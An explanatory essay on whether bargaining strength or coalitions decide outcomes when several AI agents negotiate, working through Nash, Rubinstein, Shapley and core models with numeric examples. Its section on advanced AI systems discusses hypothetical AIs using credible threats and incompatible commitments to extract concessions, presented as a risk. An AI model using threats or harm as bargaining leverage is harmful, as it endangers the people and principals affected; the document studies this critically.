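# What decides the outcome when several AI agents negotiate: bargaining strength or coalitions

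## The question and the terms it needs

Multi-party negotiation is bargaining in which three or more parties try to settle on a single agreement. Economists and political scientists have long studied it in legislatures, where no party can pass a budget alone, and in bankruptcy cases, where creditors must agree on a plan. AI researchers now study it too, because some of the parties may be AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal on behalf of a person or an organisation, called their principal. When several such agents reach a compromise, how much each principal gets might depend on its agent's own bargaining strength, such as a good alternative to the deal or skill at haggling, or on which agents form coalitions.

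A port, a railway and a town each send an AI agent to negotiate a plan for a freight terminal. If the talks fail, the port can still extend its old quay at a decent profit, the railway keeps a small contract elsewhere, and the town gets nothing. If all three must sign, the port's agent may get the best terms, because it can walk away most easily. But if two signatures are enough to get the terminal built, the railway and the town could settle between themselves, and the port's better fallback might not help it.

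Researchers already run such negotiations with more parties. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) built games in which six agents bargain over a project such as an airport. The agents must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each agent has secret scores for the options and a minimum total below which it should refuse. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five agents, including the one that proposes the project and the one that controls the budget. About 55 of the 720 deals in the base game pass. In *Digital Pantheon* (2026), agents stand in for Belgian political parties and negotiate a coalition agreement, which the researchers compare with the one the real parties adopted.

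### Fallbacks, votes and coalitions

An agent's *fallback payoff* is what it receives if the parties reach no deal. Negotiators call it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. In most of the games that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, the fallback equals the agent's minimum score, so any deal above the minimum is better than no deal. In one variant, they gave a single agent a fallback above 100, the highest score any deal can bring, so that agent does best by preventing a deal.

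The *surplus* is what a deal is worth to all parties together beyond the sum of their fallback payoffs. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates it with a house sale. The owner will sell for £50,000 or more, and a buyer will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the surplus is the £20,000 difference. Both want the sale, but each extra pound on the price moves a pound of surplus from the buyer to the owner. Muthoo defines a bargaining situation as one in which the parties share an interest in agreeing but conflict over the terms.

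With three agents, the rules must also specify whose agreement counts. The *proposer* is the agent with the right to put an offer to the vote. The *voting threshold* is the number of yes votes a deal needs: all of them under unanimity, more than half under majority rule. A *coalition* is a group of agents that agree to act or vote together, and it is a *winning coalition* if it is large enough to put a deal into force. Unanimity requires all three agents, while under majority rule any two can win and their decision binds the third. Agents may join a coalition because the payoffs favour it, or because of *political factors*, which are reasons outside the payoffs, such as trust, reputation, past dealings or a shared identity.

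A *binding agreement* is a promise that the parties cannot break because something outside them enforces it, such as a court or the software that pays out the shares. The final deal may be binding even if the alliance that led to it is not. Suppose the railway and the town promise each other to vote against anything the port proposes. A court may be unable to enforce that promise, in which case either of them can leave the alliance when the port makes a better offer.

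The evidence on AI comes from two different kinds of agent. A *reinforcement-learning agent* learns its behaviour by trial and error, guided by reward. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five such agents over 500,000 games. Each agent has a weight, and a team whose weights add up to at least 15 earns a fixed reward. In the simpler version of the game, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member of the proposed team accepts, they receive their shares and the game ends. The agents exchange offers and votes but don't use language.

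A *language-model agent* uses a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text, to negotiate in words. Abdelnabi and colleagues gave each of their agents a written brief with its role, its scores and the rules, and let it reason in a private scratchpad before it spoke. Such an agent needs no practice at the game, but it starts with habits it did not learn there. The brief can change those habits, and the same researchers made compromising agents greedy by instruction alone. A result from trained agents therefore largely reflects what the payoffs of one game reward, while a result from language-model agents also depends on the model and the wording of the brief.

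### Three agents and 100 points

For example, agents A, B and C can divide 100 points among themselves. Without a deal, A gets 30, B gets 10 and C gets 0. These fallback payoffs add up to 40, so the surplus is 60.

A random draw picks the proposer, with equal chances for all three agents. The proposer makes a single offer, which states how many of the 100 points each agent receives. The proposer votes for its own offer, and each of the other two votes yes if the offer gives it at least its fallback payoff. An offer of exactly 30 is therefore enough for A's vote, and C votes yes even if it is offered 0. The voting threshold is either three votes or two. If the offer passes, it binds all three agents, so an agent that voted no may end up with less than its fallback payoff. If the offer fails, each agent receives its fallback payoff. All three agents know these numbers from the start.

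The laboratory experiments in *Self-Interest, Inequality, and Entitlement in Majoritarian Decision-Making* (Diermeier and Gailmard, 2006) use a closely related set-up, in which three people with known and fixed fallback payoffs face one take-it-or-leave-it offer under majority rule. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) analyses a more general game. If an offer fails, there is some probability that a proposer is drawn again and the group makes another attempt. When that probability is zero, the game is the same as the one that A, B and C play.

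In a single round, an agent gains nothing from patience, and under a fixed voting rule, skill and friendship have little effect. The outcome then depends mainly on the fallback payoffs, the voting threshold and the right to propose.

### What "power" can mean

"Powerful" can mean at least three things in a negotiation, so we need to say which one we mean before arguing about which agent is the most powerful and whether it will get the most points.

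*Bargaining strength* consists of an agent's own fallback payoff, patience, information and negotiating skill. Muthoo adds tolerance for risk, since a party that fears a breakdown will make concessions to avoid one. For an AI agent, one possible source of skill is *capability*, the general ability of the underlying model. A very capable model may still have little bargaining strength if it represents a principal who has nothing to fall back on.

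*Coalition position* is how often a coalition needs the agent in order to win, whatever the agent's size or skill. L. S. Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of it in 1954. *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (2006), a retrospective on their article, describes the index as the likelihood, before the event, that a member will be pivotal. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a government needs 50. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, there are six possible orders. In each, the second party to join is pivotal because it brings the total to 50 or more. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each is pivotal a third of the time, and the party with 2 seats has the same coalition position as the parties with 49.

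The third kind of power is the *right to propose*. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, trace unequal power in group bargaining to the fact that only one person at a time can propose a course of action, while everyone else can only accept or reject it. Kalandrakis (2004), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, shows that this right can be distributed very differently from the other two kinds of power. In one of his examples, three players divide a good, and player 1's vote alone decides whether a division passes. Player 1 is also the most patient of the three. Yet player 1 expects only a ninth of the good, and the others expect four ninths each, because player 1 proposes only about 3 per cent of the time. When another player proposes, it only has to offer player 1 a twelfth of the good, which is enough that player 1 gains nothing by waiting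 for the next round.

In that committee, player 1 has the strength and the votes and the other two have the proposals, so it is not obvious which of them is powerful. Kalandrakis measures power by the share a player can expect to receive. This is a sensible way to record results, but it cannot also explain them. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made a similar complaint about the phrase "bargaining power". He granted that the advantage goes to the powerful if the word means only that "negotiations are won by those who win". If it means wealth, intelligence or skill in debate, the claim is often false. In one of his cases, a buyer bargains as an agent for a board that has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and has made no such commitment of his own, the buyer gets the house at that price, whereas a buyer with more freedom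 might have paid more.

The same difficulty arises in choosing between strength and coalitions, because both can explain one result. If the party with 2 seats gets a third of the ministries, this can be credited to its strong bargaining position or to the other parties' need for its votes. But if an agent's strength includes how much other agents need it, then strength decides the outcome by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Strength therefore has to be something that can be specified about an agent before knowing who else is negotiating or how they vote.

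In the example with A, B and C, an agent's fallback payoff is what it gets when nobody agrees with anybody. It stays at 30, 10 or 0 whatever the others do. In ordinary speech, the port's alternative to a deal with the railway might be a deal with the town, but that deal is a coalition rather than a fallback.

### Changing one factor at a time

Once the three kinds of power have separate definitions, one can test which of them matters by changing one factor, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the division changes. For example, one could lower the voting threshold from three to two while keeping the fallback payoffs of A, B and C the same, or keep the threshold and let A make every proposal.

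The effect of a fallback payoff is hard to isolate because raising it also shrinks the surplus. If A's fallback rises from 30 to 40 and the total stays at 100 points, the surplus drops from 60 to 50. If A's share then changes, either the better fallback or the smaller surplus might be responsible. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the individual fallback payoffs while keeping their sum at 60. Their groups of three students divided 100 tokens, so the surplus was always 40. The fallback payoffs were 20, 20 and 20 in some games, 0, 20 and 40 in others, and 0, 0 and 60 in the rest. They used each set under both unanimity and majority rule, which matters because a good fallback might help under one rule and hurt under the other. They also reshuffled the groups between games and never repeated the same group of three within a block of ten games, which left little room for grudges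 or favours.

The same test works for skill. Bachrach and colleagues replaced one of their trained agents with a hand-written program, gave it the same weight in the same game, and compared what the two earned. Since only the player changed, any difference in earnings comes from how each one plays.

The test cannot detect the effect of coalitions in two-party studies, because no coalition there can leave anyone out. With two agents, more than half of the votes means both votes, so majority rule and unanimity are the same rule. Each agent is necessary to every deal, whatever its fallback payoff or skill. In *Project Deal*, an experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, AI agents represented both buyers and sellers in a classified-advertisement market for the company's San Francisco employees. The experiment tested, among other things, whether stronger models would gain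 an advantage. The result bears on the value of skill but not on the effect of coalitions, because a sale needs one buyer and one seller, and no majority can impose a price on either.

Bachrach and colleagues note that earlier work on trained negotiators used two agents and so never had to deal with the choice of partners. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and cites a study that described its own fixed groups of two or three agents as too small for studying that choice. This seems too strict for three agents, because under majority rule two of them can leave out the third. At least four are needed, though, for two separate alliances with more than one member each to face each other.

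There are three views of what such experiments should find. The first is that bargaining strength decides the outcome, so an agent with a better fallback, more patience or more skill gets better terms whoever its partners are. The second is that coalitions decide it, so an agent's share depends on which alliances form and how much they need that agent. The third is that the rules, specifically the voting threshold and the right to propose, determine whether strength or coalitions matter in a given negotiation.

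## The view that bargaining strength decides

On this view, an agent's share of a compromise depends on its own bargaining strength, and its choice of allies makes little difference. The view is most plausible for negotiations where everyone must agree, because no group can then make a deal at an outsider's expense. Economists have analyzed this case in detail, and several writers on advanced AI think powerful systems could settle their conflicts in a similar way.

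### The Nash bargaining solution

The standard theory goes back to *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which considers two parties who can both gain from a deal. Nash set out conditions that an agreement between rational parties should satisfy, and proved that the only solution satisfying them all is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs.

*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four conditions, which economists call axioms. The first is efficiency, which means that no other deal would make one party better off without hurting the other. The second is symmetry, which means that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. The third is that the scale of measurement makes no difference. If we double all of one party's payoffs, or add 50 to each, the parties should still choose the same deal. The last is the independence of irrelevant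 alternatives. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a list, they should still choose it from a shorter version of the list that includes it.

These axioms also work for more than two parties, as Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes. Suppose that A, B and C must all agree on how to divide their 100 points, and call their shares a, b and c. The Nash solution is the division that maximises

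(a − 30) × (b − 10) × (c − 0), where a + b + c = 100.

The three gains always add up to the surplus of 60, and the product of three numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each agent therefore gains 20, which gives a product of 8,000. (Gains of 30, 20 and 10 would give only 6,000.) Adding the fallback payoffs back in, A gets 50, B gets 30 and C gets 20. For n parties who can divide a total freely, the general formula is

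share = own fallback + (total − sum of all fallbacks) / n.

This result also follows directly from the axioms. Since the scale makes no difference, we can subtract each agent's fallback from its payoffs, so that all three start at zero and have 60 points to divide. Their positions are now identical, so they must gain equal amounts. They may not waste any points, so each gains 20.

This argument doesn't use the fourth axiom, which is the most disputed one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms leads to a different unique solution. But the two solutions are the same when the parties have enough money, or some other common resource, to compensate each other for any change in the deal. According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, both then amount to making the surplus as large as possible and splitting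 it equally. A, B and C can move points freely among themselves, so the dispute doesn't affect them. It could matter in the airport game that Abdelnabi and colleagues built, where the agents must choose among 720 fixed deals.

The formula also shows how much a better fallback is worth. If A's fallback rises from 30 to 40, the surplus falls to 50 and each agent gets 16.7 on top of its fallback. A then gets 56.7, B gets 26.7 and C gets 16.7. A keeps two thirds of the improvement, although it has contributed nothing more to the deal. With two parties it would keep half, and with ten parties nine tenths. As long as everyone must agree, the same improvement in a fallback is worth more in a larger group.

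### Unequal weights

Equal gains follow from the symmetry axiom, which treats agents as identical apart from their payoffs. If one agent is a better negotiator, we can drop this axiom and give each agent a weight. The solution then raises each agent's gain to the power of its weight and maximises the product of the results. If the weights add up to 1, each agent gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus equal to its weight. With weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, the gains are 30, 15 and 15, and the agents end up with 60, 25 and 15.

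The weights make the theory more flexible but also easier to abuse, because we can find weights that produce any division of the 100 points that leaves no agent below its fallback. The weights therefore explain a result only if they come from something we can observe beforehand.

One possible source of bargaining strength is attitude to risk. In Rasmusen's model, each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher always raises the risk that the talks break down. Identical players split the surplus equally, while a more risk-averse player gets a smaller share.

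Nash's formula gives the same kind of result. Suppose that C values points at their square root, so that its first 25 points are worth as much to it as the next 75. Such an agent dislikes gambling with what it already has. If A and B still value every point equally, the formula now gives A and B gains of 24 points each and C a gain of 12, instead of 20 each. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would produce the same division, but here we could have predicted it from C's preferences.

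### From axioms to offers

The axioms specify a result but not how negotiators reach it. *Bargaining via Weber's law* counts this as a drawback because negotiators need a procedure. Nash also saw the need for one, and in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) he described two ways to derive a solution, one from axioms and the other from a model of the negotiation itself, in which each party chooses its own actions.

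We can try the second route for A, B and C, using the random draw and single offer from the previous section. Under unanimity, the proposer does best by offering each of the others exactly its fallback and keeping the rest.

| Proposer | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The averages match the Nash solution exactly, though no single negotiation ends at 50, 30 and 20. Whoever makes the offer takes the whole surplus, and the agents gain equally on average only because each is equally likely to make the offer. If A had a one-in-two chance and the others one in four, the averages would be 60, 25 and 15, just as with the unequal weights above. An observer who saw only those averages might credit A with greater skill when it was in fact more likely to make the offer.

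### How patience becomes strength

Patience doesn't affect the outcome of a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed bargaining in which two players can keep making offers. One player proposes a division of a pie, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and continues the bargaining. Each player values a share less the later it arrives, and a *discount factor* measures how much less. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a point in the next round at 0.9 points now.

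Call the discount factors d1 and d2. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that player 2 keeps when it makes the offer. Player 1 has to leave player 2 just enough that player 2 gains nothing by waiting for its own turn, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d1·x. Solving the two equations gives Rubinstein's formula for the player who makes the first offer:

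x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

With discount factors of 0.9 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or 71.4 per cent. Player 2 accepts the remaining 28.6 per cent at once. If it rejected the offer and made its own, it could keep 35.7 per cent, but the one-round delay would reduce the value of that share to 28.6 per cent.

Most of player 1's advantage comes from patience. If player 2 made the first offer, player 1 would still get 64.3 per cent, so going first adds only about 7 points. If both players had a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 would get just 52.6 per cent by going first. The less patient player has more to lose from a rejection, and the other player can exploit this even when no delay occurs.

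The advantage of going first also shrinks if the players exchange offers more quickly. As the time between offers approaches zero, the patient player's share in this example approaches 67.9 per cent, whoever starts. The Nash solution would give the same division with weights of about 0.68 and 0.32. We can therefore derive the weights from the players' patience, which we can, at least in principle, measure before the negotiation starts. For an AI agent, patience might depend on the principal's deadline or on how much each extra round costs to run.

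The form of the cost also matters, though. Rubinstein also considered players who have a fixed cost for every round. If player 1's cost is lower than player 2's, player 1 gets the whole pie. If it is higher, player 1 gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points, and each round costs player 1 one point and player 2 two points. Player 1 gets all 100 points, but would get only one if the costs were swapped. In this version, a tiny difference in strength determines which of these outcomes occurs, while in the version with discount factors a small difference has a limited effect.

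The procedure can also change which player has the advantage. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share they claim. This shifts the advantage from the first mover to the responder. With two equally patient players and a discount factor of 0.9, the first mover's share falls from 52.6 per cent to 47.4 per cent in the limiting case of very many rounds and a commitment cost close to zero.

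These models all have two players. Rasmusen points out that no comparable model has become standard for larger groups. With three players, a modeler has to specify who answers an offer first and who proposes after a rejection, and the theory of individual strength provides no obvious way to choose.

### Why an alliance can cost its members

If strength decides the outcome, weak agents can lose by pooling theirs. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose three equally strong parties with no fallbacks must agree on how to divide 100 points. Each gets 33.3. If two of them merge and negotiate as one, there are only two parties, so each party gets 50. The partners split their 50 equally and get 25 each, while the outsider's share rises from 33.3 to 50.

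The same thing happens to A, B and C. If B and C merge, their joint fallback is 10, A's is 30, and the surplus is still 60. Each side gains 30, so A gets 60 and the pair gets 40. B and C would have had 50 between them if they had negotiated separately, so they lose 10 points by merging. If A and B merged instead, they would also lose 10 points, all of which would go to C.

The merger fails because the pair still can't make a deal without the third party, and it has given up one of its two claims to an equal share of the surplus. In the version with a random draw, B and C would have one chance in two of proposing instead of two chances in three. *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* removes the paradox, in the example it analyses, by letting players who join a coalition keep their individual chances to make proposals. If B and C kept both of their chances,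 they would expect a gain of 40, the same as before the merger.

Merging can help players in other settings. In *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, Chae and Heidhues study cable operators and broadcasters that negotiate in two separate markets, with one operator and one broadcaster in each. They find that combining two players on the same side can increase their bargaining power. The combined player still has a seat in both negotiations, whereas B and C have only one negotiation and give up a seat in it when they merge.

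The strength view can be tested. If it is right, agents negotiating a deal that needs everyone's consent should gain nothing from an alliance that only has them negotiate as one party, and they may lose by it. An alliance that commits its members to reject any offer below a certain amount may help them, because it changes which offers can pass. But a single agent can make such a commitment too, so even then the advantage need not come from having allies.

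### Compromise between advanced AI systems

Writers who apply this model to AI mostly have in mind future systems that control large resources and have different goals. Scott Alexander gives a simple example in *The Hour I First Believed*, quoted in *Value handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Humans have made an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens have made one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, and both systems might be able to predict who would win. Alexander suggests that they could instead merge into one system that weights each AI's values by its strength or its chance of winning. If the paperclip AI would win 60 per cent of the time, its values would get 60 per cent of the weight.

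Tomasik (2013) argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values can often expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for a prize only one of them can win. The surplus from compromise is what they save by not fighting.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell that connects this to Nash. Two countries want the same indivisible territory. If they agree on the odds of a war, they could let a trusted simulation of it decide who gets the territory. Each country would have the same chance of winning as in a real war, and both would avoid the losses from fighting. Suppose the territory is worth 100 points, the first country would win 60 per cent of the time, and each side would lose 15 points from fighting. War is then worth 45 points to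 the first country and 25 to the second, while the simulation is worth 60 and 40.

This is also the Nash solution with war as the fallback, since the surplus is 30 and each side gains 15. But dividing by the odds of victory matches the Nash solution only because both sides would suffer equal losses from fighting. If those losses were 5 for the first country and 25 for the second, their fallbacks would be 55 and 15, and the Nash solution would give them 70 and 30. The side that loses less from fighting gets a share larger than its chance of winning. "In proportion to strength" is therefore ambiguous even with two parties, since "strength" can mean the odds of victory or the whole fallback.

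This model might fit AI systems better than people partly because AI systems may be better able to work out each other's strength. Clifton treats private information as one of the two most plausible reasons why rational parties go to war, because each side can be optimistic about its chances and has an incentive to exaggerate them. He cites a result by Fey and Ramsay (2011) that a peaceful settlement is sure to satisfy both sides only if war would do enough damage. The settlement has to offer each side as much as it would expect from fighting if it were as strong as it could possibly be. Suppose that each of two sides might be strong enough to expect 70 out of 100 points from a war, before subtracting the damage. No settlement is sure to satisfy both unless a war would take at least 20 points from each. Systems that could verify each other's strength could settle even if war would do less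 damage than that.

The other reason is commitment. Clifton suggests that AI systems may be relatively transparent to one another and able to modify themselves, which could make their promises easier to believe. He describes a construction by Moshe Tennenholtz in which two programs read each other's code before they play, and each cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own. Neither player can then gain by submitting a different program. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023) studies what agents could achieve with extreme transparency and credible commitments. It presents the results as an upper limit for advanced AI and says that the systems of the time lacked these abilities.

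Commitment can change the terms of a deal as well as enforce it, as in Schelling's example of the house buyer. Suppose everyone knows that C has bound itself to reject anything below 15 points. When A or B proposes, it must now offer C 15 instead of 0, and the averages become 45 for A, 25 for B and 30 for C. This artificial fallback raises C's average by 10 points. But if A binds itself to demand at least 60 and B at least 50, no division of 100 points can satisfy both, so the talks fail and the agents lose the whole surplus.

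Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people who oversee them, may rush to make such commitments first. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, raises the same concern about incompatible demands. Clifton proposes a more careful commitment, in which an agent would carry out its threat only if the other side refused a particular split. Both sides would use the Nash solution or a similar rule to choose that split. He admits that this fails if the agents use different rules or make slightly different estimates of the payoffs. A longer procedure with alternating offers, like Rubinstein's, might be more robust. He isn't confident that AI systems would bargain peacefully by default, partly because human overseers may dictate how they bargain and partly because training may give them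 humanlike habits. His argument is therefore much weaker as a prediction of what AI agents will do than as a reason for designers to build in such procedures.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible and make deals easier to find and negotiate. They also write that the outcome of any bargaining process depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what would happen without an agreement, which is close to the view that bargaining strength decides.

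Yet one of their examples shows that a weak party can do very well. Suppose most people want a fairly conventional utopia, while a small group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other accessible galaxies, both would get nearly everything they want, even if the minority started with very little power. A, B and C can't make this kind of deal because they all want the same points. Relative power matters most when the parties value the same things and one side's gain is the other's loss.

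Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice could threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. In the Nash formula, such a threat lowers the victim's fallback. Suppose A can credibly threaten to leave C 15 points worse off if the talks fail. C's fallback drops from 0 to −15, the surplus rises to 75, and each agent gains 25. A now gets 55, B gets 35 and C gets 10. B gains as much from the threat as A does, though B threatened nobody. The result doesn't depend on how an agent got its fallback, so a compromise based on bargaining strength may reward agents for being willing to do harm.

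Timing may also matter. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. It argues that deals tend to reflect mutual benefit while nobody knows who will end up with power, and that this changes once people find out. If so, bargaining strength would influence late deals more than early ones.

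### When some of the parties can agree without the rest

The main objection to the strength view is that the formula for n parties assumes, as in two-party bargaining, that either everyone agrees or everyone receives its fallback. The formula ignores what a pair could achieve without the third party, so it can't be used to predict the outcome for A, B and C when two votes are enough.

Most of the examples from AI have only two sides, so this problem doesn't arise in them. If a third superintelligence joined the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, each system's chance of victory would depend on which systems fought together, so no single number would measure its strength.

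A defender of the view can answer that many agreements need everyone's consent. If three people own a house and all of them must sign to sell it, no two of them can sell it without the third. The formula describes their position correctly, and alliances give them no extra options. This is a good defence, but it limits the view to negotiations that require unanimous consent.

A more ambitious reply extends the formula to include what each group could achieve. The Shapley value does this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the orders in which a coalition could be assembled. When all three agents must agree, it gives A, B and C the same result as the Nash formula. The first two to join bring only their fallbacks, and the last also brings the surplus of 60. Each agent comes last in a third of the orders, so it gains 20 on average. Unlike the Nash formula, the Shapley value would also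 take account of anything pairs could produce on their own.

*Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, claims to prove that the Nash solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value are equivalent. The CoCo value combines the parties' best joint plan with the result of a contest between them. A later post in the series, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, describes the payoffs as the result of the agents splitting into two opposing coalitions, each of which tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

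This answers the mathematical objection but departs from much of the original view. An agent's share now depends on how well every possible group containing it would do against everyone else. Two agents with equal bargaining strength (the same fallback, patience and skill) could receive different amounts because one is more useful to the others as a coalition partner.

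## The view that coalitions decide

On this view, when three or more agents negotiate, they mainly compete to get into the winning coalition. An agent can do well without any fallback if the others want its vote, and it may get nothing despite an excellent fallback if two others settle without it. The view is most plausible under majority rule, where a deal binds even the agents that voted against it.

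### What each coalition can secure

Game theorists describe this kind of negotiation with a *characteristic function*, written v. For each possible coalition, it gives the total that the members can secure by acting together, whatever the other agents do. When A, B and C need only two votes, any pair can award itself all 100 points, so the function is

v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0

v(AB) = v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 100.

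A's fallback payoff of 30 no longer appears in this description because A receives it only if no offer passes, and B and C can always pass one that gives A nothing. Under unanimity, A could block such an offer, so v(A) would be 30, and a pair could secure only the sum of its members' fallbacks. Lowering the threshold to two votes makes the three agents interchangeable in this description, although the agents themselves have not changed.

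The function gives only each coalition's total, and as *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) notes, it doesn't specify how the members divide it. One way to narrow the possible divisions is to look for a stable one. A coalition can *block* a division if it could secure more for its members than the division gives them. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can block.

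For A, B and C under majority rule, the core is empty. Call their shares a, b and c. To stop each pair from blocking, we need

a + b ≥ 100, a + c ≥ 100 and b + c ≥ 100.

Adding these up gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 300, so the shares would have to total at least 150, but there are only 100 points to divide. Some pair can therefore always do better for itself. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the same example and calls the emptiness of the core "the formal content of an unstable alliance".

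Suppose A and B plan to take 50 points each. C, which would get nothing, can offer A 60 and keep 40. B would then get nothing, so it can offer C 50 and keep 50. Then A has a reason to make B a better offer, and so on. The cycle stops only when an offer passes.

We can also measure how unstable a division is by the most that any pair could gain by breaking away. An equal split gives each pair 66.7 points, so each could gain 33.3 by breaking away. Any other division leaves at least one pair with more to gain, so 33.3 is the lowest this measure can go, which is called the *least-core value*. If a pair would lose at least 33.3 points by breaking away, for example through damage to its reputation, the equal split would be stable.

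The proof also depends on any two agents being able to take all 100 points. If a pair could get only 60 without the third agent, a stable division would need only 90 points in total, so an equal split of 100 would again be stable. The core is empty only if each pair can secure more than 66.7 points. In another example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the pairs can secure 26, 16 and 16 points, and all three agents together can secure 36. Stable divisions exist in this case because they require only 29 points in total.

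When the core is empty, the payoffs don't determine who will be in the coalition, but they may still determine what its members get. Moldovanu (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games*, studies a model in which three players form coalitions. If the core is empty, only a coalition of two can form, and a fixed list of "outside options" gives its members' payoffs. For three agents dividing 100 points by majority, the list would be 50, 50 and 50, since these are the only amounts that add up to exactly 100 for every pair. Whichever pair forms, its members get 50 each and the third agent gets nothing.

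### Votes and coalition position

The Shapley value gives an answer even when the core is empty, because it averages each agent's contribution over all possible orders instead of looking for a stable division. In a given order, agent i contributes

v(the agents before i, plus i) − v(the agents before i).

In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, each party was pivotal in a third of the orders, so each gets 33.3 out of 100 points. These values would stay the same if a government needed 51 seats instead of 50, because a large party and the small one together have exactly 51.

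Bachrach and colleagues, whose trained agents earned shares close to the Shapley value, list the axioms behind it. Agents that add the same amount to every coalition must get equal shares. An agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing. When two games are combined, an agent's share is the sum of its shares in each. With 49, 49 and 2 seats, the first axiom is enough to give the three parties equal shares, since any of them can replace any other. Nash also required equal treatment of parties in identical positions, but his parties could differ in their fallbacks, which don't appear in the function that gives each coalition's value here.

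The small party has more than 24 times as much power per seat as a large one. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik discuss a similar case, in which small shareholders have more power per share than two large shareholders with equal holdings. This suggested to them that the situation would be highly unstable.

They also warned that a voting system can hide a bias that its designers never intended. *Voting power*, on the blog Numbers and Shapes, describes an example from the early European Economic Community. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A resolution needed 12. Since all the other countries had an even number of votes, they could never reach exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference and its Shapley value was zero. If another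 country with one vote had joined and the threshold had stayed at 12, Luxembourg would have gained power even though it still had only one vote.

Suppose one member of the parliament moves from the first large party to the second, so that the parties now have 48, 50 and 2 seats. The first party and the small one have only 50 seats together, so no majority is possible without the second party. The second party is pivotal in every order except the two in which it comes first, which gives it 66.7 points and the others 16.7 each. The small party has lost half its share, although it still has 2 seats.

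The core is no longer empty either. *The Core*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, presents a theorem that when coalitions either win or lose, the core is empty exactly when no player has a veto. If some players have one, the others get nothing in the core. Here the party with 50 seats would get all 100 points. Its Shapley value is 66.7 because the Shapley value measures what each agent contributes on average, while the core measures what each agent can insist on.

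Jackson and colleagues also consider four parties that divide $100 million and need an 80 per cent majority. Two of the parties belong to every winning coalition, so any division of the whole sum between those two is in the core. But this doesn't settle how much each of them gets. They have to agree with each other, as under unanimity, so their own bargaining strength might decide the split.

### Shares in proportion to seats

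Coalition governments usually divide ministries among parties in proportion to the seats each contributes, a pattern known as Gamson's law after the sociologist William Gamson. Under this law, if a party with 49 seats governs with a party that has 2, the large party gets 49/51 of the ministries, or 96.1 per cent, and the small one gets 3.9 per cent. *The portfolio allocation paradox* (Warwick and Druckman, 2006) describes this near-perfect relationship as perhaps the strongest empirical finding in political science.

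The political scientist William Riker argued that parties will build coalitions just large enough to win, because any extra member would want a share of the rewards without being needed. A *minimal winning coalition* is one that would lose its majority if any member left. In the parliament with 49, 49 and 2 seats, all three pairs are minimal winning coalitions, so this condition rules out only a government of all three parties.

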